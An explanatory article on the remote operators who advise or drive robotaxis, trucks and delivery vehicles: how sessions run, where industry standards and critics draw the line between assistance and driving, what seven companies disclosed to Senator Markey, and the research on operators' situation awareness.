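# Remote operators of driverless vehicles, delivery robots and drones

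## What does a remote operator do?

A remote operator helps, supervises or drives a vehicle, robot or drone from somewhere else, usually from a desk with screens and over a wireless link. Companies that run robotaxis, delivery robots and self-flying drones employ remote operators because the software cannot handle every situation. The work ranges from answering a single question about a row of traffic cones to steering the vehicle. Remote operators for robotaxis mostly answer questions, and they have usually not been watching the vehicle before a question arrives.

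A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 gives a fair picture of a remote operator's job. A robotaxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was driving away empty. A nine-year-old pupil got out of a car queueing in the opposite direction and crossed quickly between the stopped vehicles. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the robotaxi's speed at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. The robotaxi braked, hit the girl near its right headlight and stopped in its lane. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

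After the crash, a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, did what a driver would have done. The agent phoned 911 and later gave the car directions to move out of the lane to the kerb further up the street, where it stayed until the police came. In the NTSB account, the agent played no part in the braking. Waymo has a US-based Event Response Team that manages the aftermath of collisions and deals with the emergency services, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The NTSB had not determined the cause of the crash when it published its account in March.

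### Why driverless vehicles still need people

Remote operators help driverless cars interpret situations that no map can record in advance, such as signals from road crews, police officers and other drivers. *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo's description of its remote help, gives the example of a building site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the car's software may send a question about which lane the cones close. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights but sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* recounts that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and the waiting cars blocked traffic.

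A remote operator's advice can't help a car that has no way out. On 4 July 2026, after the San Francisco fireworks, crowds and unexpected road closures trapped around a dozen Waymos, some of them until their batteries ran flat. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that roadside crews and tow trucks had to clear them. Advice also can't help when the last passenger leaves a door open. The car isn't allowed to drive off like that, and Jalopnik describes Waymo paying tow-truck drivers $20 or more to come and shut the door.

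Police sometimes move a driverless car themselves. During a shooting in Austin, Texas, an officer climbed into the front seat of a Waymo and, while in contact with the company, took nearly a minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a nearby garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the whole episode lasted under three minutes. Near Redwood City, California, a fire closed a freeway and police sent drivers back against the normal direction of traffic. A Waymo could not do this, and when remote help failed to free it, the company called 911 to ask officers to drive it out. That account comes from Libero.it's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*, an Italian summary of a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases of police or firefighters taking the wheel.

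The reasons vehicles request remote help change as their software improves. Seven companies answered questions about remote help from Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) gives an unusual road closure as a typical reason for the company's driverless trucks to request help. Motional, a robotaxi company, wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and going around things. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how far the total fell.

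When operators help only on request, some failures don't reach them in time because the software doesn't detect a problem. In November 2026, shortly after California banned its robotaxis from freeways, Waymo recalled them over their handling of closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one of the incidents behind the ban. Highway police had set up a rolling road block, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. A Waymo tried to drive past the patrol car, though any operator could have explained what the car was doing.

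### The basic terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. It performs the dynamic driving task, which means steering, braking, accelerating, and monitoring and responding to the road in real time.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the automated driving system (ADS) information or advice, and the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. Terminology varies between documents. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, found one document that uses "remote management" for remote driving, monitoring and assistance, and another that uses it for everything except driving.

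A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state, such as parked at the kerb, that a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue. The movement that gets it there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) defines the condition as one that minimises the risk of a crash. A car that has stopped safely in a traffic lane may still block an ambulance.

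Situation awareness is perceiving what is in a scene, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who has not been monitoring or controlling the automation is out of the loop and has to build that awareness from nothing when a request arrives.

Latency is the delay on the link between vehicle and operator. One-way latency is the time a signal takes to travel in one direction. Waymo gives a median of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Loop delay is longer because it runs from an event at the vehicle to the vehicle's response to the operator. It includes a trip in each direction and the processing at both ends, but not the operator's reaction time.

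### One session, step by step

A session is one connection between an operator and a vehicle, from the request for help to the operator's release. The order of events is much the same at every company, though the details differ.

Before the session, nobody watches the road ahead of the car. Wolf and colleagues, who diagrammed the whole process with experts from vehicle makers, fleet operators and mobile communications, treat this "unmonitored" driving as the desired state. The ADS keeps sending the car's position and condition to the control centre. A fleet manager uses this data to track the whole fleet, handles schedules and error messages, and passes driving problems to a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time.

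When a Motional car's software meets something it classes as ambiguous, the car makes a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and requests help, so most of the company's remote sessions take place at a standstill or at very low speed. A Waymo does not have to stop. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, its automated driving system keeps driving while a request is open, and may send one even when it could proceed with confidence. Waymo also says the system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, but outsiders cannot check this because the company treats the underlying counts as trade secrets.

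The request contains a question or a plan. Waymo relies mainly on questions. Motional's car describes the situation to the operator and proposes a way through it, and the operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area.

Software assigns each request to an operator. At Waymo, it selects a free agent certified for that type of request, since the tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. At Tesla, operators watch a queue of requests and, according to Tesla's letter, "do not connect to vehicles at will".

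Waymo shows its remote agents live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D rendering of what the car has detected around it. Agents can rewind the video to try to find out how the car got into difficulty. The robotaxi company Zoox also lets its operators hear what the car's microphones pick up and see the automated driving system's planned next move.

At Waymo, the operator may respond by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated scenes, drawing a path for it. In one of the company's illustrations, an operator's guidance helps a car on a blocked, narrow street make room for a truck by using a private driveway, which its software normally avoids. Elsewhere, the operator sets waypoints on the road, reviews the resulting route and confirms it.

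Before acting on the operator's answer, the ADS checks it against current sensor data, because the street may have changed since the operator looked at it. Waymo's letter describes a video in which the ADS held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. According to May Mobility's letter, the ADS in its shuttles can also reject, adjust or delay whatever the operator suggests.

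Once the question is settled, the system returns the operator to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Given the latencies above, the network accounts for very little of that time, so most of it must go to assigning an operator and to the operator understanding the scene.

If nobody can resolve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and the company sends a crew. If the link drops during a session, Motional's ADS is designed to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. A collision also starts a session, through an alert. Waymo designs these alerts to reach an operator in roughly 100 milliseconds for confirmation, and designs the ADS to pull over whether or not the operator answers. The Santa Monica car stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb later, on the agent's directions. The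 NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the car did not pull over sooner.

A passenger sees much less of this. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times during a flash flood in May 2026, turning a 20-minute commute into two and a half hours. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), she recalls that an agent had to reverse the car out twice, once "manually". The other time, the car waited in the water for five to ten minutes and then pulled out without help. At one point the app estimated a 54-minute wait for a roadside crew. The word "manually" seems to conflict with Waymo's statement, three months earlier, that nobody at the company can start driving one of its cars remotely. But she may well have seen the ADS follow a path that an agent had proposed,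 which would look the same from inside the car.

### When the operator drives: takeover and hand-back

Where a company allows remote driving, the operator drives the vehicle in the middle of the session instead of sending an answer for the ADS to check and carry out. The operator takes control at the takeover and returns it to the automation at the hand-back.

Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine people with at least a year's experience of teleoperation to fill in a template with what the vehicle and the operator should do at each stage, from self-driving to remote operation and back. Five worked on remote driving and four on remote assistance. Their answers describe how a few specialists think the process should go, rather than how companies run it. Wolf and Diermeyer knew of no earlier publication that set the process out.

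In remote driving, the vehicle notifies the operator while it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the operator assesses the situation. Once the vehicle has reached a safe state, the operator takes over and selects one of the control methods the vehicle offers, and the vehicle approves the choice. The operator then sends driving commands and watches the vehicle carry them out. The vehicle monitors the commands and can intervene if something goes wrong.

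Handing control back to the vehicle takes more steps than taking over. The operator must bring the vehicle past the obstacle and into a safe state, and then request self-driving. The vehicle must check its confidence that it can drive itself from there and approve the request. The ADS resumes driving only after this approval, and the operator keeps watching until the operator and vehicle disconnect. One of the experts insisted that the vehicle must also notify the operator when self-driving is available again, since otherwise the operator has to guess. Wolf and colleagues add that a vehicle can leave a minimal risk condition only if the reason for the stop no longer exists and the ADS can continue along its route.

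These checks guard against a moment when each side treats the other as the driver. The experts also rated 57 pieces of information for the operator's screen, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). An indicator of who is in control scored 1.8 for remote driving, both while the operator drives and during the hand-back, and 2 for remote assistance.

Remote assistance also needs a hand-back to the automated driving system (ADS) when the operator has planned a stretch of the route. The simplest hand-back is automatic. The vehicle follows the operator's waypoints, checks that it is back on its original course and continues driving. If that fails, the operator tells the vehicle to stop and returns it to the ADS while it is stationary.

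### On call, on watch and in the driver's seat

Waymo objects to comparisons between its agents and aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration, while Waymo's agents answer a request and move on. This is how the company can have about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars. In its letter, Zoox describes a team that monitors the fleet, but says its operators are not "in the loop" until the automated driving system sends them a request. These descriptions can both be true, because tracking vehicles' positions on a map is different from watching the traffic around one car.

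An operator who watches a single vehicle continuously can act without a request, for instance by stopping a car with a defect it has not reported, but this takes sustained attention. Wolf and colleagues cite research for the view that one person cannot support a vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time, because building situation awareness takes too much mental effort. They therefore split the work between two roles.

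Shi and colleagues explain when a remote operator has to watch the vehicle. Remote driving includes watching by definition, since the operator has to see the hazards. In remote assistance, watching is optional as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which its makers designed the ADS, because there the ADS avoids collisions by itself. Watching becomes mandatory when the operator's advice takes the vehicle outside those conditions. For example, if the ADS has detected an object and the operator marks that patch of road as drivable, the ADS may disregard the object and might not avoid a collision, so the operator has to keep watching until the car is through.

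Much of what researchers know about people taking over from automation concerns someone sitting in the car. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) explains that in Level 3, or conditional, automation, the car drives and the person in the driver's seat may do something else but must be ready to take over when signalled. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, describes the sequence. When the car reaches the limit of what its system can handle, it issues a takeover request and begins a precaution such as slowing down. The driver then has a fixed amount of time before the system disengages to drop the other activity, grasp the situation and start driving.

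That driver has advantages a remote operator lacks. The driver has been in the car all along, can feel it brake, can look over a shoulder, and has only one vehicle to think about. The operator may have been helping a different car in a different city a minute ago. On the other hand, the driver has a hard deadline. Robotaxis and driverless trucks are mostly Level 4, which means that the ADS must be able to reach a safe stop without human help. Interiano says Aurora requires that the truck's safety should not be affected if an operator fails to respond for any reason, and that the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A slow answer then mostly delays the passengers and the traffic behind. During remote driving, the consequences can be worse, because the operator has to see the hazard over the link and brake for it.

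## What separates advising a vehicle from driving it?

An operator who uses a steering wheel and pedals to control a vehicle remotely is clearly driving it, while one who checks whether its cabin is clean is only assisting. Most remote help falls between these two cases, and people disagree about whether it counts as driving or assistance. The classification matters commercially because a company whose operators only advise can describe its cars as driving themselves.

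### How the standards draw the line

The terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" come from J3016, the engineering standard that also sets out the numbered levels of automation. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, added them in the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Section 3.23, as Shi and colleagues quote it, defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice, by a person elsewhere, to a vehicle running without a driver. It is meant to let the trip continue when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. Section 3.24 defines remote driving as "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task or its fallback, which is the response to a failure or to conditions outside the system's design. Remote driving includes braking, steering,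 accelerating and changing gear.

Because the second definition includes the word "part", a person who only brakes is a remote driver, even if the software steers. Distance hardly matters, since J3016 allows a remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, as long as that person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls.

For assistance, the standard also requires the ADS to perform the driving task at all times, but it does not require the person helping to act in real time, according to *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021). The standard's examples of assistance include suggesting a path, changing a goal and classifying an object.

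In an interview with SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, explained the difference using a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The robotaxi can get past only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If a person in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, that is remote driving, and Wendling classes the vehicle as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the pass by itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4. Bogdoll and colleagues put remote driving lower, at Level 1 or 2 for as long as it lasts.

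The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme within SAE, published a best practice in November 2023 to clear up confusion between remote assistance and remote driving. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* recounts the document's main example. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The automated driving system (ADS) sends its sensor data to an assistant, who confirms that the lines are right, and the ADS then follows them round the equipment. The assistant has no duty to notice dangers and step in. Choosing destinations, monitoring and customer support are separate jobs, even if the same person does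 them.

Some other bodies use different tests. A briefing for a European symposium, EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), describes assistance as help with tactical functions, such as choosing when to change lane, but not with operational ones, which are the moment-to-moment steering and braking. A proposal for a UN working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, also describes supporting "tactical functions" while the ADS performs the entire driving task. But J3016 lists the planning of tactical manoeuvres as part of the driving task. The proposal is consistent with J3016 only if the ADS makes the final plan and treats the person's contribution as a suggestion.

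In 2023, the British Standards Institution widened its definition of remote driving to include watching the road from beyond line of sight "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" (BSI, 2023). Under that wording, someone who watches one car, ready to press a stop button, is driving it even if they never press the button. A team that only tracks a fleet on a map is not driving, because the definition depends on the purpose of the watching.

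### From a yes-or-no answer to a steering wheel

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the published methods of remote control by the part of the driving software that each one replaces or adjusts. That software works in three stages: it senses (detects and identifies objects), plans (chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed) and acts (sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes). The survey covers six methods, and the table below adds the simplest kind of help, an answer to a question.

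| What the operator does | What the operator decides | What the vehicle decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | One fact about the scene | Everything else, including whether to go |
| Approves a plan or picks a path | Which of the options to take | Which options to offer, then exact path, speed and timing |
| Corrects perception | Whether a marked area is an obstacle or free space | Path, speed, steering and braking |
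| Sets waypoints | Roughly where the vehicle should go | Exact path, speed and how to avoid obstacles |
| Draws a trajectory | The path and the speed along it | How to steer and brake so as to follow it |
| Drives under shared control | Steering and speed from moment to moment | Whether to override a dangerous command |
| Drives under direct control | Everything | Nothing; it carries out the commands |

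The methods near the top leave the operator less to do but require more of the vehicle's software to work. A car with a failed planner cannot use waypoints, because it has nothing to turn them into a safe path. Direct control needs only a camera, a network and working actuators, so it can rescue a vehicle when most of its software has failed.

In one form of path selection, which Majstorović and colleagues call interactive path planning, the vehicle builds a grid map of its surroundings and searches it for many possible paths, favouring smooth ones that do not cross lane markings. It groups similar paths and shows the operator the best one from each group, overlaid on the camera picture. Once the operator has chosen, the vehicle adjusts the path to keep clear of obstacles and drives it. Operators at Argo AI, a self-driving company in the 2021 survey by Bogdoll and colleagues, had less choice,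 as they could only authorise actions that the ADS had recommended.

Operators use perception modification when a car has stopped for something harmless, such as a shadow that its software has classified as an obstacle. The operator sees the detected objects in a 3D scene with video laid over it, draws a polygon around the false obstacle and approves the change. The ADS then treats that area as free space and drives on. An operator can also mark an area as an obstacle.

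To set waypoints, the operator usually clicks points on a map or a camera image, and software joins them into a path. The vehicle tries to follow the path while adjusting for what its sensors detect, so it may end up somewhere slightly different. One researcher had the operator drive a simulated car through a virtual copy of the scene, and the real vehicle followed the points the simulated one recorded.

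An operator who sends a trajectory sets both the vehicle's path and its speed at every point along that path. In one design, the operator supplies a few metres at a time, and the vehicle stops at the end of each segment unless another has arrived. A second design converts every movement of the operator's wheel and pedals into a short trajectory that ends with the vehicle stopped.

Under shared control, the operator has a steering wheel and pedals, and the vehicle executes the commands unless they appear unsafe. If a collision or a departure from the road looks imminent, the vehicle's controller overrides the operator. One version continuously measures risk and gives the automation more authority as the risk rises. Most of the versions in the survey had been tested only in simulation.

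Classifications disagree on whether giving a vehicle a trajectory counts as driving it. Majstorović and colleagues count trajectory guidance as remote driving, along with shared and direct control. A later study, *Introducing ROADS* (2025), excludes remote driving from its scope but compares three methods, including dragging a mouse to build a trajectory. Part of the difficulty is that assisting and driving can look the same to the operator. Two operators could click the same points on the same picture. An operator whose vehicle plans its own movement from those points is assisting. By Majstorović and colleagues' classification, an operator who also sets the speeds, and whose vehicle must follow the points exactly, is driving.

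Shi and colleagues propose settling such cases by where the vehicle processes the operator's input, regardless of the equipment on the operator's desk. The person is assisting if the input goes into the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. For example, an operator might turn a steering wheel to show whether a car should go round an object or over it. This counts as assistance because the wheel does not move the car, and the software treats the gesture only as an answer. The rule is clear and fits the survey's treatment of trajectories, which go to the controller that steers the vehicle along them, but outsiders cannot apply it without knowing how a company's software is built.

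Researchers have rarely compared the methods with each other. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) found only one published comparison of trajectory guidance with direct control, and one of perception modification with direct control. Trajectory guidance worked better than direct control with delay and on slippery roads but took longer, while correcting perception put less mental load on the operator. Neither result is strong evidence on its own. *Introducing ROADS* describes an evaluation of six methods by eight industry experts, who wanted a complete system to combine shared control, collaborative planning and perception modification. That mix includes both driving and assistance, so these experts evidently saw the two as complements.

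### What the seven companies allow

Senator Markey asked seven companies whether they ever let remote operators drive. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox answered that their operators do not or cannot. Waymo answered the same way but disclosed a tool for moving a stopped car. Only Tesla said its operators may take direct control. These are the companies' own descriptions, and only Waymo mentioned an outside audit of its remote assistance.

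The trucking company Aurora gave one of the firmest answers. Interiano writes that Aurora designed its system not to accept remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, whether from staff or from an intruder. Its specialists can only offer information and advice. May Mobility's agents have no access to the electronic system that controls steering and braking. They suggest or approve driving choices that may take a shuttle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", so they belong with the operators who approve plans and propose routes.

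Motional's agents, who approve or amend the car's plans, may also direct it to move or to stop safely at an emergency scene. The company says its ADS "cannot cede driving authority to a remote operator". At Zoox, operators assess the scene or suggest a path. Bogdoll and colleagues noted in 2021 that Zoox's operators also labelled objects on a touchscreen, which is a way of correcting the car's perception. Nuro is the vaguest of the five. In its letter, it describes "limited, structured input" and says it designed the ADS to override any input that could create a risk.

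Tesla's letter covers far more of the range from advice to direct control. Tesla's operators can advise the car, change its path or destination, unlock doors, reboot systems and "nudge" the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. Tesla lists the nudge among its discrete commands, separately from direct control.

An operator may take direct control only after every other option has failed, and only for a limited time. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less, the ADS must grant access, and the car then cannot exceed 10 mph. Another part of the letter sets a stricter condition, that direct input can begin only from a standstill. The car checks the connection quality and the health of its own systems before accepting any command, and it also limits acceleration. Direct control is meant to get a car out of a bad position without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee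 to reach it.

These limits make the arrangement much safer than remote driving at traffic speed, but a car at 10 mph covers about 4.5 metres in a second and can still hit someone. Tesla's letter does not state whether the ADS would still brake for a pedestrian while the operator drives. If it would, this is a form of shared control; otherwise, the operator has full direct control and must see the pedestrian over the link.

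Tesla also did not disclose how often its operators take over. Futurism reported that Markey found this "especially concerning" because Tesla's operators may drive. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suggested that companies keep such figures private because they would show how far away truly autonomous vehicles are. That may be right, but a company with very few interventions might also keep its figures private to hide its rate of progress from competitors.

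Tesla's arrangement has some support in the standards. ISO 7856 (ISO, 2025), an international standard for low-speed Level 4 vehicles on fixed routes, allows a remote person to support the vehicle by temporarily performing the driving task. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* says the standard's scope includes remote driving "under very limited conditions". The chair of J3016, however, would call a vehicle that depends on remote driving Level 3. ISO 7856 also does not cover robotaxis that roam a city.

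### Waymo's case and Koopman's objection

In *Advice, not control*, Waymo argues that its agents aren't drivers because they only answer requests, don't continuously monitor any car and give advice that the ADS may reject. Waymo adds in its letter that it doesn't design the requests to help avoid collisions in real time. The ADS handles braking and evasive action throughout.

Waymo also cites a 2025 audit of its remote assistance programme by TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation that spent several days at one of the programme's sites. According to Waymo, the auditors assessed training and daily practice, considered whether the agents' activities were assistance or driving, and confirmed that the programme followed the AVSC best practice.

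The audit is better evidence than a company's word, but Waymo's summary supports only the fairly narrow claim that the agents' work fits the industry's description of assistance. It does not show that their advice is safe. The industry also wrote the best practice that the audit applied. Aurora says it "led the charge" for the definitions, and SAE Update (2024) notes that AVSC members must agree unanimously before they publish anything, so every member has a veto. That does not make the document wrong, but an audit against it cannot answer a critic who thinks the industry drew the line between advising and driving where it was convenient.

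Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, is one such critic. He published *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* in February 2026, the day after Waymo testified to a Senate committee. He accepts that Waymo's agents do not steer cars, but argues that they still do some of the driving, because an agent who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has completed part of the dynamic driving task. He says this happened before a reported Waymo mishap.

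Waymo told the committee that the ADS is "always in charge" of the driving task. Koopman replies that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. Waymo also called the agent's contribution "just one additional input". Koopman notes that an accelerator pedal has for decades been one computer input among many, and the person pressing it is certainly a driver. He suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2, where a human shares the driving, for a few tens of seconds during each request, and then return to Level 4. He sees the practical questions as who is accountable, what qualifications the agents need and whether the car and the agent together are safe enough.

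The wording of J3016 partly supports him. The driving task includes detecting objects and events, which covers recognising and classifying them. Yet the standard also gives classifying objects as an example of assistance. Bogdoll and colleagues observed in 2021 that if the ADS must perform the whole task, then strictly speaking an assistant could classify an object but could not pass the classification on. They placed such systems at Level 4 or 5 anyway. Shi and colleagues reach the same result through a rule that information for the sensing stage counts as assistance. Under both approaches the agent who reads the traffic light is an assistant, but that follows from a choice about where assistance ends and driving begins.

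Koopman's Level 2 suggestion is weaker. Wendling describes a Level 2 driver as someone who must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over with or without notice. Waymo's agents don't do that, and they have no brake to press. Calling the car Level 2 would wrongly imply that it has such a supervisor. Koopman might answer that the lack of a supervisor is the problem, but relabeling the car would not provide one.

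His earlier remarks show how narrow the disagreement is. In AutoVision News he called the AVSC document "useful and timely" and said it made clear that remote assistance has no responsibility for safety-critical functions. He can approve of that rule and still think Waymo breaks it whenever the car's safety depends on an agent's answer.

### Motion, refusal and mistakes

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "driving" to cover several questions that are better asked separately: who controls the vehicle's motion in real time, who can refuse, and whose mistake can cause harm.

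Waymo has the stronger argument about who controls the car's motion. When a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the ADS has to brake without waiting for an agent in Arizona or the Philippines. An agent who takes several seconds to answer could not control the car's movement. The same is true of ordinary remote help at Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox. A Tesla operator who has taken direct control does control the motion, so network delay matters to Tesla in a way it does not to the others.

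A vehicle's power to refuse a remote operator does not by itself make that operator an adviser rather than a driver, so it separates the companies less well than they suggest in their letters. Under shared control, a vehicle can overrule a person who is plainly driving. Tesla's ADS has to grant access before an operator can drive at all.

It also protects against only some errors. If an agent suggests a path and a pedestrian is standing on it, the car can detect the pedestrian and stay put. But if the car requests help because its software is unsure whether a traffic light is red, it may have no way to check the agent's answer. Zoox writes that even if an operator's picture is out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". But the robotaxi can only check guidance against its own perception, which may differ from reality in the same situations that lead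 to a request. Interiano more carefully says that the truck's ADS acts safely on suggestions "to the full extent of its capability".

An operator who corrects the ADS's perception can weaken even that check, because the ADS may then disregard an object it has detected. The company can still say that the ADS is driving, but on that stretch of road the car's ability to avoid a collision depends partly on whether the operator looked properly.

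An operator's mistake can cause harm even if the operator never controls the vehicle, as a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin showed. Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none. Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the trucks, and May Mobility wrote that its agents cannot override the vehicle and referred him to federal crash data. Aurora and May Mobility answered as if people who don't drive the vehicle can't contribute to a crash, but they can, just as a passenger can by wrongly telling a driver that the road is clear.

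Both sides are partly right. Waymo's agents do not drive in the sense that matters for reaction time and network delay, but they do share in the driving for the purposes of training, record-keeping and blame. In August, AVSC (2026) published a second best practice, which covers the training, assessment and human limits of the people who do this work.

### The 2 mph tool

Waymo built a tool for moving a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent on the Event Response Team could use it to prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of 17 February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo discloses the tool in its letter directly after stating that no human at the company can start driving a car remotely.

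This tool is the closest to driving of everything Waymo describes. An agent who answers a question or proposes a path leaves the steering and speed to the car. With this tool, a person tells the car to go, and it moves at a set speed with its wheels at a set angle. J3016 counts real-time performance of even part of the driving task as remote driving, and gives steering and acceleration as examples. Waymo's best defence is that the speed and steering angles are fixed, so the agent has little to decide and may be doing no more than pressing a button, much like a Tesla operator using the nudge.

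It is harder to tell who can refuse. Waymo says in general terms that its ADS rejects unsafe path suggestions, but it doesn't say whether that applies here. A car that has failed to clear the lane by itself may also have a fault, so it could misjudge the shoulder. Waymo's account of the TÜV SÜD audit does not mention the tool.

An agent's mistake could hurt someone standing on the shoulder, perhaps a passenger who has just got out. At 2 mph the car covers about 0.9 metres a second, so the person would have some time to move away, and an impact would have a twenty-fifth of the energy of one at 10 mph, Tesla's limit. Leaving the car in a lane of fast traffic could easily be more dangerous. That is a good reason to have the tool, and it would still be one if Waymo called it remote driving.

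Waymo could settle the classification by disclosing whether the prompt goes to the car's planning software or straight to its controls, which is Shi and colleagues' test, and whether the car would stop by itself for a person in its way. If the car would stop, the agent has given it permission to move. Otherwise the agent is driving it, even at low speed, because only the agent can prevent the collision.

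## How long does it take to understand an unwatched scene?

Before remote operators can advise a vehicle well or drive it safely, they have to work out what is happening around it. People can make a first move at the controls in about three seconds. Judging what the surrounding traffic is doing takes about ten or twenty seconds, and working out why a vehicle has stopped can take minutes. Most of these measurements come from drivers in cars and people watching videos, so they are only a rough guide to how long operators at a desk need.

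### What an operator is missing

The engineer Mica Endsley developed the standard account of situation awareness in research on military pilots. She divides situation awareness into three levels: perception of what is in a scene, comprehension of what it means and projection of what will happen next.

A driver builds up all three levels of awareness during a journey. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, reviewed the research and accepted the three levels as a starting point. But they argued that Endsley's idea of awareness growing throughout a task does not fit remote operators, who "drop in" on a scene with no earlier knowledge of it.

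The operator's perception is incomplete because they have not seen the area the vehicle came through. They may have missed a sign for a lane closure a hundred metres back, or a child who walked behind a parked van just before the video appeared. A driver in the car could have seen both.

Understanding a scene often depends on having seen the minutes before it. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a crowd in the road. A driver might edge slowly through pedestrians who are in the way, but not through people gathered round a casualty. A remote operator who has just joined may be unable to tell which kind of crowd it is, while a driver who saw the person fall would know. It can be just as hard to tell who has already yielded, because a van driver who has stopped to let the car through looks much like one waiting to park.

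To anticipate what comes next, the operator needs to know the vehicle's planned movements and what other people are likely to do. When the vehicle is waiting at a junction, the camera picture alone may not show whether it is about to turn across the oncoming traffic or go straight on.

Operators also have some advantages over a driver in the car. The vehicle's sensors may detect things a person would overlook, and other vehicles in the fleet may already have reported the same obstacle. These advantages mostly help operators perceive what is there, and are much less help in working out what a van driver meant by stopping.

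### What people notice in a driving video

For a separate study, *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) showed ten British drivers eight silent videos that the researchers had filmed from a car on motorways, main roads, country roads and residential streets. When each video stopped, the drivers recorded themselves saying what was happening and what they thought would happen next.

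Researchers usually measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking set questions about it. Mutzenich and colleagues instead studied what people report unprompted, sorting more than 8,000 words of answers into themes. When viewers described the present, 30% of their references were to the road itself, such as its type and layout, 21% were to other vehicles, and 21% were to their own position and decisions. When they predicted the future, the largest share, 43%, concerned what their own car would do. Being told to imagine that they were driving must have raised that figure. Still, an operator who doesn't know the vehicle's plan lacks the information these viewers used most.

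About 15% of viewers' references to coming hazards were comments that the road was clear or that nothing would happen. Set questions can miss this kind of awareness, which matters for operators because they often have to confirm that a vehicle can proceed.

The viewers began to predict before they had finished understanding the scene. Asked what was happening on a bend, one said she would be slowing down because she could not see round it. In another video, the car was following a courier's van. Every viewer mentioned the van, and some expected from its logo that it would soon stop to deliver a parcel. Mutzenich and colleagues conclude that comprehension and prediction develop together, and that a prediction can affect what a person notices. Endsley also rejects the idea that her levels are separate steps.

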